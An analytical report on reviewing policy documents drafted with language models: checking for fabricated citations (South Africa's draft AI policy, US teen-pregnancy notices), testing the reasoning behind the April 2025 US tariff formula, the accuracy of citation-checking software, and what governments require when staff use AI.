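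Reviewers' skills may also fade over the years. Fourie and colleagues list deskilling among the risks of using models in policymaking, for both institutions and individuals, but they give no measurements. The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22 per cent of those done without the tool after its introduction. Other things may have changed in the meantime, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from weighing evidence. It is unknown whether officials who draft with chatbots get worse at analysis.

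Model-written drafts also lack some of the clues that reviewers use to decide where to look. A person in a hurry leaves typing errors, half-finished references and repetitive paragraphs, but a model's weakest paragraph is usually as grammatical and well formatted as its best. Reinhart and Rogoff's published table also showed no sign of a problem, but errors this hard to spot used to be rarer in rushed work.

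### The case for model help

A department that banned models would give up some benefits. At Ireland's central bank, staff who used a model for the document task scored 17 per cent higher for quality and finished sooner, and the weaker performers gained most. On a data-analysis task, however, staff who used the model produced work of 12 per cent lower quality than staff without it. This is awkward for policy work because reviewers are least likely to catch errors in the analysis.

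The largest trial in a public institution took place in Pakistan's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received a legal chatbot and training in how to use it, the second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. They estimate that a district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3 per cent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the judges weren't deciding cases faster by deciding them worse.

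The training seems to have mattered. It increased use of the chatbot fourfold compared with the general course. It also moved judges towards tasks such as improving text they had already written, and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. The chatbot also linked its answers to the source passages. Mehmood and colleagues' evidence on quality is indirect, though, because a false statement that no party notices won't lead to an appeal.

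Gosciak and colleagues' results also favour using a chatbot, on average. On the 35 questions in the table, a correct suggestion raised the caseworkers' accuracy by about 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18. If p is the share of suggestions that are correct, the chatbot helps overall when:

35 × p > 18 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above about 34 per cent, which any current chatbot should manage on such questions. On the easy questions, the chatbot has to be right at least two thirds of the time to avoid lowering caseworkers' accuracy overall. They already get 75 per cent of these questions right, so good advice can add at most 25 points, while bad advice takes away about 50. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers got 85 per cent of the questions right.

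The caseworkers missed some of the benefit because they also ignored good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Telling officials to distrust models would lead them to ignore more good advice.

An average is a reasonable way to judge a model's help with thousands of separate benefit questions, where each mistake affects one client. A policy document is different because its claims depend on each other and everyone reads the same text. If a model improves 60 paragraphs but puts the wrong number in a formula, the document may be worse than one a slower official would have written alone.

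## Which checks catch which errors?

Even careful rereading rarely exposes a false reference or a misused number. To find these errors, a reviewer has to look up the source or work through the reasoning. Checking sources takes less time and expertise than checking reasoning, so it makes sense to do it first. Hardly anyone has measured how long either kind of check takes, so most estimates are rough guesses.

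### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

A reviewer can first check that a cited work exists by putting its title into a search engine and, if nothing turns up, looking at the journal's contents page and the author's list of publications. This takes about five minutes per reference and catches most fabricated citations. It can also make reviewers suspect genuine works that databases cover badly, such as pamphlets, older government reports and translations.

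Next, the reviewer compares the journal, year, pages and link in the citation with the real ones. This adds a minute or two and catches errors that would make a real work hard for readers to find. HealthDay reported that at least 21 links were dead in the MAHA report, which had 522 footnotes. Even a working link may lead to a different work.

The reviewer then has to check whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. They compare the sentence with the relevant passage, looking at who took part in the study, what the researchers measured and how firm the finding was. Half an hour may be enough for a clear paper, but a technical one can take a specialist a day. This check catches citations that don't support the claim, but not errors in the study itself, like those in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt, or evidence that the drafter left out.

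The seven citations in the US teen-pregnancy notices show what each question adds. Democracy Forward's filing describes how a legal assistant with experience checking citations for legal briefs and comments on regulations looked for them. She pasted each citation into Google and got exact matches for only two, O'Donnell and Hebert-Beirne. For the other five, she checked the contents page of the journal issue, or the publisher's online library in Klaus's case, and found none of them. She also searched the supposed authors' websites, CVs and entries in PubMed, an index of medical research, and found three similar titles, all in other journals.

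If she had searched only Google, she would have reported five missing articles. The longer search showed that two of the five probably don't exist and that the other three resemble real articles. The lawyers could then compare those real articles with the department's claims.

The comparison took no expertise for Manhart, because the real title ends in "Among Urban 18-39-Year-Olds" and the department was writing about adolescents. For Sinai, somebody had to find out what the article reviewed. The plaintiffs didn't discuss whether Polis and Zabin's real article supported the department. Its title refers to "perceived infertility" among unmarried young adults, so it might support a claim about what young people believe but probably not one about how to prevent pregnancy.

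The two citations that Google matched also need to be checked for whether they support the claim. O'Donnell's piece is one page long and, judging by its title, defines health promotion, so it is very unlikely to show that a programme works. The pelvic health study measured only knowledge. None of the seven citations therefore appears to be evidence that body literacy reduces teenage pregnancy, although two are genuine and correctly cited.

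An agency can ask the drafter for a copy of every source with the relevant passage marked, which is less work than searching for the sources itself. A drafter who has read the sources can send them in minutes, and one who got them from a chatbot will soon find out that some don't exist. The legal assistant couldn't be certain that Klaus's pamphlet had never existed, but a reviewer inside the department could have asked to see it. Someone still has to read the marked passages, since a drafter can attach a real but irrelevant paper.

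### How many references should a reviewer check?

Reviewers who are short of time may check a random sample. The chance that a sample misses every bad reference depends on how many there are. South Africa's draft AI policy listed 67 references, of which at least six were fictitious, as Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports. If exactly six were bad, the first reference a reviewer draws is sound with a probability of 61/67. If it is sound, the next is sound with a probability of 60/66, and so on. The chance that ten draws are all sound is:

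61/67 × 60/66 × 59/65 × … × 52/58 = 0.36

A reviewer who checked ten references at random would have passed the list about 36 per cent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other documents. Its last column shows how many random checks are needed for at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad reference.

| Document | References | Known to be bad | Chance that ten checks find none | Checks needed |
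|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, draft AI policy | 67 | 6 | 36% | 26 |
| ENISA threat report | 492 | 26 | 58% | 53 |
| South Africa, immigration white paper | 148 | 102 | Almost zero | 3 |
| US teen-pregnancy notices | 7 | 5 | Zero (there are only seven) | 2 |

Spending fifteen minutes checking three of the white paper's references would very probably have exposed the problem, because a small sample is a good way to discover that a list is mostly bad. Nobody seems to have checked even that many.

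A sample with no false references is much weaker evidence that the whole list is sound. If South Africa's AI policy had contained 16 false references, nearly a quarter of the list, ten random checks would have missed all of them about 5 per cent of the time. If it had contained only one, they would have missed it 85 per cent of the time.

Sampling can miss false references, so it is the wrong method when the aim is to publish none. A single one was enough to damage some of these documents. Reviewers should check that every reference exists if a model helped to find, format or translate any of them, if a sample has turned up even one fake, or if the document is high-stakes. At five minutes per reference, checking ENISA's report would take 41 hours, or roughly a working week. Checking South Africa's much shorter list would take less than a day, compared with the 11 months or more that the country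 has lost on its policy.

Sampling is more reasonable for a long, low-stakes reference list that the drafter compiled from works they had read. It can also help when checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for, which takes longer. A reviewer might read the source for every claim that the conclusion depends on, then check a random sample of the rest.

### Testing the reasoning

The April 2025 tariff formula would have passed most checks on its sources, because the papers and trade figures were real. Six further tests check the argument, and the first five take a few hours in total.

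| Test | What it exposes in the tariff formula | Rough cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim in plain words | The assumption that unfair barriers cause deficits | 10 minutes; anyone | Assumptions the reader shares |
| Compare each label with the calculation | "Tariffs charged to the USA" that include no foreign tariffs | 20 minutes; anyone who can follow the formula | Errors in correctly labelled figures |
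| Match each parameter to its source | A retail-price figure used for import prices | 1–2 hours; some economics | A formula that is wrong whatever the values |
| Try extreme cases | Absurd rates for some trade patterns, and imports that fall below zero | 30 minutes; school algebra | Most wrong parameter values |
| Vary the parameters | Rates that depend heavily on debatable numbers | 30 minutes; a spreadsheet | Which value is right |
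| Ask a specialist to derive the result without seeing the draft | Effects on exports and currencies left out | Days or weeks; a paid expert | Mistakes common in the specialist's field |

Restating a formula in plain words can expose a questionable assumption. The tariff formula looks technical because it contains Greek letters, but it divides the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from it, treats the result as that country's trade barriers, and sets a tariff at half that figure. In this version, readers can more easily see that they should ask why a deficit would measure trade barriers, a question that was easier to overlook in the note's technical language. However, a reader who already believes that deficits come from cheating will find nothing odd in the plain version.

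**Labels.** The reviewer lists a number's inputs and compares them with its name. The figures that the White House called "tariffs charged to the USA" can't measure foreign tariffs, because no foreign tariff is among their inputs. The same check shows that "trade deficit" here means the deficit in goods only, since the calculation leaves out services.

Reviewers can run this test even without the formula if they have the data, as James Surowiecki did with the published rates.

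**Parameters.** The reviewer writes down how the draft defines each parameter, how the cited study defines it, and what value the study gives. This comparison would have caught the retail-price figure in the tariff formula.

An ordinary source check could easily have missed this error. The note's sentence about low pass-through to retail prices is close to the cited study's finding, so a reviewer who compared only those two would probably have accepted it. To find the error, the reviewer would also have had to compare the sentence with the note's own definition of φ, which refers to import prices.

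This test also catches the missing minus sign on the elasticity, a harmless slip that might have made a reviewer check the rest more carefully. The test can't show that a formula is the wrong one to use, so someone could correct every parameter and still have a tariff based on bilateral deficits.

**Extreme cases.** A formula that seems reasonable for ordinary inputs often gives absurd answers for unusual ones. These examples use the trade office's parameter values, which cancel out, and the trade figures are invented:

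- *A trade surplus.* The United States buys $60 million of goods from a country and sells it $80 million. The formula gives (60 − 80) / 60, or −33 per cent. Taken literally, this means that the US should pay people to import that country's goods. The White House charged such countries 10 per cent instead, so the floor did not come from the formula.
- *Almost no trade.* A small territory sells Americans one $1,000 shipment and buys nothing. The formula gives 100 per cent, and the announced rate would be 50 per cent, exactly as if the shipment were worth $100 billion. In practice, the Falkland Islands got 41 per cent, more than China's original 34.
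- *High barriers and balanced trade.* A country puts a 100 per cent tariff on all American goods, but sells Americans no more than it buys. The formula gives zero, so this country gets the 10 per cent minimum.
- *A very large tariff.* By the office's reasoning, a tariff of 125 per cent, which China briefly faced, cuts imports by 125 per cent. Imports can't fall by more than 100 per cent.

The case of high barriers and balanced trade is the most damaging, because if a country with severe barriers can score zero, the score doesn't measure barriers. The very large tariff shows a separate fault, which is that the shortcut treats big price changes like small ones. Using the correct pass-through makes this worse, because calculated imports then reach zero at a tariff of about 26 per cent, well below the 46 per cent announced for Vietnam.

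**Varying the parameters.** The reviewer recalculates the result with other defensible values, and with any value that somebody has questioned. For Indonesia, the rates after halving and before the 10 per cent floor are:

| | Pass-through of 0.25 | Pass-through of 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 2 | 64% | 17% |
| Elasticity of 4 | 32% | 8.5% |

The highest rate is more than seven times the lowest. A minister who saw this table would know that the choice of two numbers mattered as much as anything Indonesia had done. The table would also make it easier to notice that the published values cancel out exactly, which could be a coincidence but is something a reviewer should ask about.

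The table doesn't show which rate is right. Even a stable result wouldn't have proved the answer correct, because a badly designed formula can give nearly the same wrong answer for every reasonable value.

The last check is a **fresh derivation**, in which a specialist gets the question without the draft's answer. This case involves two questions. If the office asked how high Indonesia's barriers to American goods are, an economist would ask for Indonesia's tariffs and regulations. If it asked what US tariff would balance trade with Indonesia, the economist would probably want to know how the tariff affects American exports and the dollar, both of which the note left out. If the two answers differed, the office would also notice that its formula had merged two questions into one.

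The specialist should work out an answer before seeing the draft, because people rely less on a machine's answer when they have already committed to their own. The closest example of this kind of check is Ignatenko and colleagues' work on the best tariffs for the United States. They had seen the formula, but they worked out the tariff from a trade model instead.

A fresh derivation costs far more than the other tests, so it is realistic only for documents that affect large sums of money or bind many people. It also requires judgement, because two competent economists can derive different tariffs without either making a mistake. The office would have to explain the difference rather than simply accept the outsider's figure. The specialist also needs permission to say that the question is a bad one.

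### What can software check?

Citation-checking software automatically checks whether a cited work exists. It picks out the author, title, journal and year, searches for them in databases of published research, and flags any reference without a close match. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a free tool that compares a single reference or a whole list with several databases and returns results within seconds.

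These tools reduce the manual work but don't remove it. In *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era*, Lechowicz writes that his tool can often verify most of a bibliography automatically. He looks up the rest by hand, and it includes both real errors and works that no database lists. Policy documents cite many laws, web pages and government reports, so they probably leave more to check by hand than academic papers do.

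A specialised tool can detect fake references much more accurately than a general chatbot. *CiteAudit* presents both a test set and a checker, and compares the checker with other systems on 467 fake and 2,889 genuine references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports the results. The checker caught all 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 100 genuine references, or 3.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 caught about 78 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flagged 1,380 genuine references, or 48 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed 116 fakes, about a quarter.

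A list like South Africa's has 6 false references and 61 assumed to be sound. At these rates, GPT-5.2 would flag about 5 of the false ones and 29 of the sound ones. The reviewer would then have to check half the list by hand, and at least one false reference would probably still get through. The specialised checker would flag all 6 false references and about 2 sound ones.

That checker's developers also ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful. The fakes came from published papers, and databases cover academic work better than the reports and web pages that ENISA cites. Still, the gap in false alarms is large enough that a general chatbot looks like a poor choice for this task.

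Damien Charlotin, a researcher who looks for invented citations, ran his own software on South Africa's draft AI policy. It flagged at least four citations that don't appear to exist, according to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*. News24 found at least six. The software may have missed a couple, but four would have been enough to stop publication if the department had run a similar check. No accuracy figures for Charlotin's tool appear to be public. Techdirt expects start-ups to sell citation checkers that are as unreliable as the chatbots, so a department should ask any seller for the tool's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

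Even a perfect checker of this kind would show only whether a cited paper exists. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, warns that verifying a citation doesn't show that the paper supports the sentence citing it, and that checking for support remains the author's job. The articles by Manhart and Sinai are real, so their citations would pass once someone had corrected the details.

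Detectors of machine-written text are less useful to a reviewer. They estimate whether a model wrote a passage, not whether the passage is right. They also raise many false alarms when used to find single machine-written paragraphs, as in Suvanto and colleagues' test on British parliamentary statements. A high score is a reason to ask the drafter how they wrote the passage and to check it more closely, but a passage with a low score still needs all the other checks.

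GPTZero, which sells such a detector, also took part in the citation test. It wrongly flagged 1,358 of the 2,889 genuine references, or 47 per cent. This error rate is a reason to redo GPTZero's count of the bad references in KPMG's report by hand.

Some officials may want a second model to review the argument as well as the citations. The closest evidence is Litvak's experiment with planted errors in psychology papers, but he didn't count false alarms, so his result doesn't show how much time a reviewer would waste on them. GPT-5.2 would also look like a decent citation checker if we knew only that it caught 78 per cent of fakes, and not how often it raised false alarms. Nobody appears to have published both detection and false-alarm rates for reasoning errors in policy documents.

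A second model may share the first one's misconceptions, so its approval is weak evidence that a draft is correct. It is probably most useful for producing specific objections that a person can test. Models correct fewer false claims when the claims appear in a writing task, so "Does a bilateral trade deficit measure the other country's trade barriers?" is a better prompt than "Improve this briefing on reciprocal tariffs".

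### What does a provenance record add?

A provenance record is a log of which parts of a document a model produced, from what prompt, and who checked them. It shows reviewers where to look for errors but doesn't catch them by itself. The prompt may be the most useful entry, because a reviewer who sees that the drafter asked a chatbot to "add references to support this paragraph" will open those sources first.

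An invented entry for the tariff formula might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | φ is 0.25 |
| Meaning in the draft | Pass-through to import prices |
| Meaning in the source | Pass-through to retail prices |
| Origin | The drafter's reading, or a model's answer (prompt attached) |
| Checked by | Name and date |

Whoever filled in the two lines on meaning would probably have noticed that they didn't match. The last line makes it harder for reviewers to assume someone else has checked.

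Fourie and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as unverified until somebody has checked it against the original sources, and making a named person answerable for each decision the model contributes to. They also argue that disclosure should increase as the model goes from improving the language to contributing to the substance.

The three authors give an example in their own guide, where they disclose that a model helped collect and synthesise the sources, criticised key parts of the text, wrote the first draft of a summary table and helped with the final edit. They write that they verified every factual claim and source. This disclosure is more useful than saying only that they used AI, because a sceptical reader knows to check the table. They don't name the model, give the prompts or say which author checked which claim. Those omissions seem reasonable in a short guide, but a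 tariff schedule or a safety regulation would need a fuller disclosure.

A record would also help after something goes wrong. In South Africa, officials could have looked up whether the false references came from ChatGPT or from the Chilean document, and then searched for other passages from the same source. ENISA could have shown which footnotes its model had edited.

Provenance records depend on the drafter's honesty. The two suspended South African officials hadn't disclosed their use of ChatGPT, and people who hide a chatbot from their manager will also leave it out of a log. A government chatbot that saves its conversations automatically would help, but not if staff use another one on their own phones. An entry takes a minute or two when the drafter writes the claim, and much longer if someone has to reconstruct it months later. No published trial appears to have measured whether such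 records reduce errors.

### When the decision-maker has already chosen

Trump made his final decision on the tariffs less than three hours before he announced them, which left enough time for several of the tests. An economist with the formula could have restated it, compared its labels with its inputs and tried the extreme cases in about an hour, and might have found the pass-through error in the rest of the afternoon. It is unknown whether anyone ran these tests.

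A finding at that stage would have helped only if the economist could reach someone willing and able to delay the announcement. Trump had already passed over weeks of work by his own trade staff, so he would probably have passed over another expert's objection too.

Corinth and Veuger explained the trade office's pass-through mistake on AEI's blog and hoped the White House would correct it. A White House official defended the figure instead. Trump soon suspended most of the higher tariff rates, but the trade office did not correct its calculation.

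Checks work when the person who signs a document wants it to be right, or when someone else can refuse to let it through. If neither is the case, a reviewer can still file a dated, written objection. That would not have changed the tariff on Indonesia, but judges, legislators or journalists could later use such an objection to find out whether officials knew about an error.

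## What do governments permit and require when staff draft with models?

Most governments let their staff draft with language models and tell them to check the output. Few explain what checking involves, and hardly any require a specialist to test the argument. Some older rules on the quality of official information require more than the new AI rules do and apply whether or not anyone used a model.

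### How much official drafting involves a model?

No government appears to count the policy documents its staff draft with models, and official figures count tools instead. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, reported that 11 agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. An entry may be anything from a small pilot to a chatbot for a whole department, so these figures show fast growth but not how many documents it affects.

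Many of the tools analyze documents rather than draft them. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to classify each public comment as supporting or opposing a proposed rule, and that the Transportation Department sorts comments in a similar way. But according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to repeal.

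Samson and colleagues found that city staff and experts in Amsterdam named simplifying official prose and summarising long documents as the everyday uses of language models. Both are less risky than drafting a rule, though a summary can leave out the most important finding.

In a British trial in the last three months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, a language model built into office software. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the government's published evaluation. That is their own estimate, and it doesn't show whether their documents got better or worse. Measured savings range from about a third of the time in the Irish central bank's experiment to almost none in Colorado.

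### The US Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. The story drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee at a December 2025 demonstration recalled a presenter telling more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that legal and policy experts usually do that work.

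The department's main reason was speed. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need even a very good rule, only one that was "good enough."

This timetable could leave staff nearly a month to check a draft that takes 20 minutes to write. If a proposed rule cites 200 sources and comparing each with the text takes half an hour, one person would need 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. But Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone" with rules, and staff who have to check several drafts a month would not have that much time for each.

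According to one staff member, the presenter called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". This is more worrying because an agency explains its reasons in the preamble, and a judge examines those reasons when someone challenges the rule as arbitrary and capricious. The document Gemini produced in the demonstration appeared to lack the regulatory text that people have to obey, so it was mostly the explanation the presenter had dismissed.

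Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try such tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Nobody appears to have identified a published rule that Gemini drafted. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to lead the government in this, and one called it "a marketing thing". The plan may be smaller than it sounded in January, or the department may have carried on without announcing it.

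### The department's new order

The clearest development since then is the Department of Transportation's (2026) general policy on AI, a formal order dated 26 August that binds all staff and contractors. Whenever they use AI to prepare what the order calls a final action document, "a qualified and responsible employee" must check and validate the output.

The order creates a real duty to validate drafts, but it doesn't define "final action document." A proposed rule is not final in the usual legal sense, so the department could argue that nobody has to validate a proposal until it is about to become binding. By then the public would already have commented on the unchecked version. The order also doesn't define validation, so an employee could either read the draft for sense and sign it or look up every source.

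Stricter oversight applies to "high-impact" AI, a category from a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025. The category covers output that serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on, for example, health and safety. A rule on aircraft maintenance would certainly have such effects. But the department could say that its staff chose the policy and Gemini only worded it, so the output might not count as a principal basis. For aviation, the order also delegates approval of high-impact uses to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can therefore approve its own use of the tool.

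The department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move any official records into the proper filing system. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued five days before the date on the order, explains how to decide which inputs and outputs qualify. If a drafter wrongly decides that a prompt isn't a record, it will be deleted long before anyone asks about it. For example, outsiders found the false references in South Africa's draft AI policy and the Canadian health plan weeks or months after publication.

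A department unit can ask for a waiver if it has a "compelling business reason". The order requires the deciding official to justify a refusal in writing, but it doesn't require any justification for an approval.

The published order contains errors that another check might have caught. Its effective date reads "JULY XX, 2026". Its reference list places the Freedom of Information Act in title 49 of the US Code, which covers transport, instead of title 5, and dates an executive order on scientific standards two months too early. These look like ordinary human mistakes and are no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

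### How other governments' rules compare

The table compares the department's order with the main guidance in four other places: Britain's *AI Playbook* (2025), Australia's policy on responsible AI use in government (2024, since updated), the Canadian federal guide to generative AI (2023, since updated) and the European Commission's guidelines for its staff (2023). South Africa does not appear to have an equivalent rule for the whole government.

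| Rule | Binds or advises | Disclosure | Who answers for the result | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Transportation Department order | Binds staff and contractors | Public list of AI uses | "A qualified and responsible employee" | That employee validates results in final documents |
| UK *AI Playbook* | Advises | Encourages openness | Teams should settle who is responsible | Keep meaningful human control |
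| Australian policy | Binds most federal agencies | Public statement on each agency's AI use | An official accountable for the agency's AI use | Mostly left to separate staff guidance |
| Canadian federal guide | Advises | Tell people when a model produced content | The institution and the user | Check content for accuracy |
| European Commission guidelines | Instruct staff | Not the main concern | The staff member | Never copy output directly into public documents |

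None of these rules appears to require an independent specialist to test a policy draft's reasoning, and none appears to set its own penalty for skipping the checks. A binding Canadian directive requires outside experts to review some automated systems, but it covers systems that help decide individual cases, such as benefit claims, not policy drafting.

The Commission's rule against copying output directly has the strictest wording, but it may be the easiest to get around, because a user can comply by changing a few words. It was also written for the Commission's own staff, and ENISA is a separate agency.

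Most of the disclosure duties apply to organisations rather than documents. As Skerry (2026) explains in *Don't Believe the Hype*, US law has required agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses since 2022. Skerry works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. The inventory may show that a department owns a drafting tool, but not which paragraphs of a rule came from it.

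The EU's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty for each document. From August 2026, it was due to require anyone who publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose if AI generated it. But the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Nearly every government document goes through some review and has an official publisher, so officials could claim the exemption even if nobody has opened the text's sources.

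South Africa has imposed the clearest personal consequences. iAfrica reports that the minister promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Two departments suspended officials. They acted without a published rule on when staff must disclose that they used a model, so the punishment looks somewhat arbitrary, although staff presumably already had to check that references exist before ChatGPT was available.

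### Rules that already applied

Officials had a duty to be accurate before they began drafting with language models. The US Information Quality Act of 2000 led the White House budget office to issue guidelines on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information that agencies publish. Agencies must have a procedure for affected people to request corrections. Separate instructions from 2004 require agencies to have influential scientific information peer reviewed before releasing it.

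These rules cover both false sources and bad reasoning, since a report that cites invented studies is not objective, but they are hard to enforce. The agency itself decides whether to grant a correction request, and US courts have generally refused to let people sue under the act. The Transportation Department lists the act among the references in its AI order and tells staff to follow existing information-quality standards, which is sensible but adds no new way to enforce them.

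Britain's *Aqua Book*, the government's guidance on the quality of analysis, deals more directly with reasoning. The Treasury first published it in 2015, after errors in the award of a rail franchise. It distinguishes verification, which means checking that a calculation does what its designers intended, from validation, which means checking that it suits the question. It also recommends that someone other than the analyst assure the quality of the work, with more effort for riskier decisions.

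Verification of the US tariff formula of April 2025 should have found that it used a retail-price figure where it needed an import-price one. Validation should have identified the larger problem, that a bilateral trade deficit doesn't measure another country's barriers. The *Aqua Book* would have called for both checks even if an economist had written the formula by hand. But it is guidance, and a minister in a hurry can overrule the analyst.

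Courts have also had to choose between relying on existing duties and writing new rules for lawyers who use models. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reports that one US appeals court considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-generated material, but decided in 2024 that existing duties were enough. Another appeals court has proposed a rule that would require human verification from January 2027.

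The court that relied on existing duties has since enforced them. In February 2026 it fined a lawyer $2,500 over an unverified AI-generated brief and a lack of candour about it, which suggests that existing rules can work if they are enforced. The court's notice cited the wrong rule, one about bankruptcy appeals, and later commentators repeated the error. There is no evidence that AI caused the error.

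### Contract clauses

Governments can also require disclosure through contracts. After a local news outlet exposed false references in Deloitte's health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, a new clause required bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" and gave the government the right to assess AI risks before or after awarding a contract. iAfrica attributes the clause to "the Canadian government", but the province had commissioned the report, so the clause may well be provincial rather than a rule for all federal contracts.

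The clause covers only what bidders intend at the time of the bid. A consultant who uses a chatbot months later to find support for a paragraph due the next morning may not have planned to do so. A buyer would learn more from a second declaration on delivery, with copies of the sources. British procurement guidance suggests questions about AI that public bodies can ask bidders, but it doesn't require them to ask.

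US agencies must also manage and disclose their own use of generative AI when they evaluate bids, according to *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026).

### The CRAFT principles and a real case

Fourie and colleagues wrote their guide, which has no legal force, for policymakers in any country. Its acronym, CRAFT, stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy is a fair test of the guide because, according to the department, staff had used ChatGPT when working on the policy.

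| Principle | What it asks for | Likely effect on the South African draft |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately, and stay able to work without it | Managers would have known that staff were using ChatGPT |
| Rigour | Check output against original sources and use specialists where needed | Would have exposed the false references |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributes to | Somebody would have had a reason to check before publication |
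| Fairness | Look for groups and views the model has under-represented | Little effect on the references |
| Transparency | Disclose the model's role, more fully as it moves from wording to substance | Might have prompted reviewers to look, depending on how staff described the editing |

Of the five principles, only rigour is a direct way to find false references. Control, accountability and transparency make it more likely that somebody will check for them. Fourie and colleagues partly accept this, writing that transparency supports a policy's legitimacy only where the other four principles have already been applied.

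The transparency principle asks for less disclosure when a model only improves the language. The South African officials said they had used ChatGPT for editing, and ENISA likewise described minor editorial revisions, so both could have followed the principle with a brief disclosure that reassured their readers. This is a gap, because a model can damage a reference while tidying it. Any use of a model on references should count as substantive, however small the task seems.

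The CRAFT principles also apply only when somebody uses a language model. The *Aqua Book* would still apply to a tariff formula that an adviser worked out by hand.

Control is hard to put into practice. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Amsterdam's city government and found that even technical staff struggled to relate a model's benchmark scores to their own work. Some said they would be tempted to just pick the model with the highest raw score. The city now publishes a simplified comparison of the models it has tested. This helps officials choose a model deliberately, as the principle requires, but it doesn't show whether they check what the model writes.

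### Do agencies follow the rules?

The evidence on compliance is thin, and much of it comes from critics. Timm, a lawyer, writes that watchdog reports show US agencies neglecting their duties to disclose generative AI in procurement, and argues that this neglect encourages staff to use unapproved tools. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network, an advocacy group, sued several agencies for records of AI use in rulemaking. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Mintz (2025), the agencies had acknowledged the group's requests from June and July but had not supplied the records. Slow replies to such requests are common in Washington and don't prove that an agency is hiding something.

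The Transportation Department does keep its inventory. The catalogue entry for the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows an update on 22 October but still gives the period covered as 1 October to 15 November 2025, which ended before the Gemini demonstration. If that period is right, the inventory would not show what became of the plan.

No government appears to have published an audit that samples finished policy documents, records how staff used models in each one and checks the references. Such an audit would cost little. The closest is the apparently unpublished review of past documents at South Africa's Home Affairs department.

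### Should disclosure and specialist sign-off be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory disclosure say that people affected by a policy should be able to find out how officials made it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has suggested that transparency can make agencies' AI systems more legitimate and help outsiders review them. Reviewers can also use disclosures to decide where to look first.

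There may also be a legal case for disclosure. US agencies already have to disclose the technical studies and data behind a rule, and Skerry cites an argument that this duty extends to computer models. By July 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) was reporting growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. This problem seems most serious when a model makes a judgement, for example by sorting thousands of comments into support and opposition. When a model only words a decision officials have made, a judge can still assess the written reasons.

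The best argument against compulsory disclosure is that honest people lose trust by complying. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. An official who expects that reaction, or who has read about the South African suspensions, has a good reason not to disclose. A disclosure rule could therefore identify careful users without identifying careless ones. Blanket statements about AI assistance also carry little information, and readers will stop noticing them once every document includes one.

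The objection to specialist sign-off is delay. Skerry argues that properly verifying a model's work on the evidence for a rule, including what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. Nobody seems to have measured this. Her claim is plausible for a novel economic analysis but much less so for a routine update with 20 familiar sources. If she is right, agencies that check the work properly save no time by using a model, and the 30-day target is realistic only for agencies that don't check properly.

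Sign-off can also turn into box-ticking, since reviewers tend to rely on one another. It is harder to sign without checking if the rule requires evidence of the check, such as the marked sources or a table of the results that other values would give.

It seems better to base specialist review on a document's stakes than on whether staff used a model to draft it. A tariff schedule or an aviation rule would then be reviewed however it was drafted, so staff couldn't avoid review by hiding their use of a chatbot, and the review would also catch errors made by people. Staff could then routinely disclose the details of their model use within the department, and the department could publish a shorter statement.

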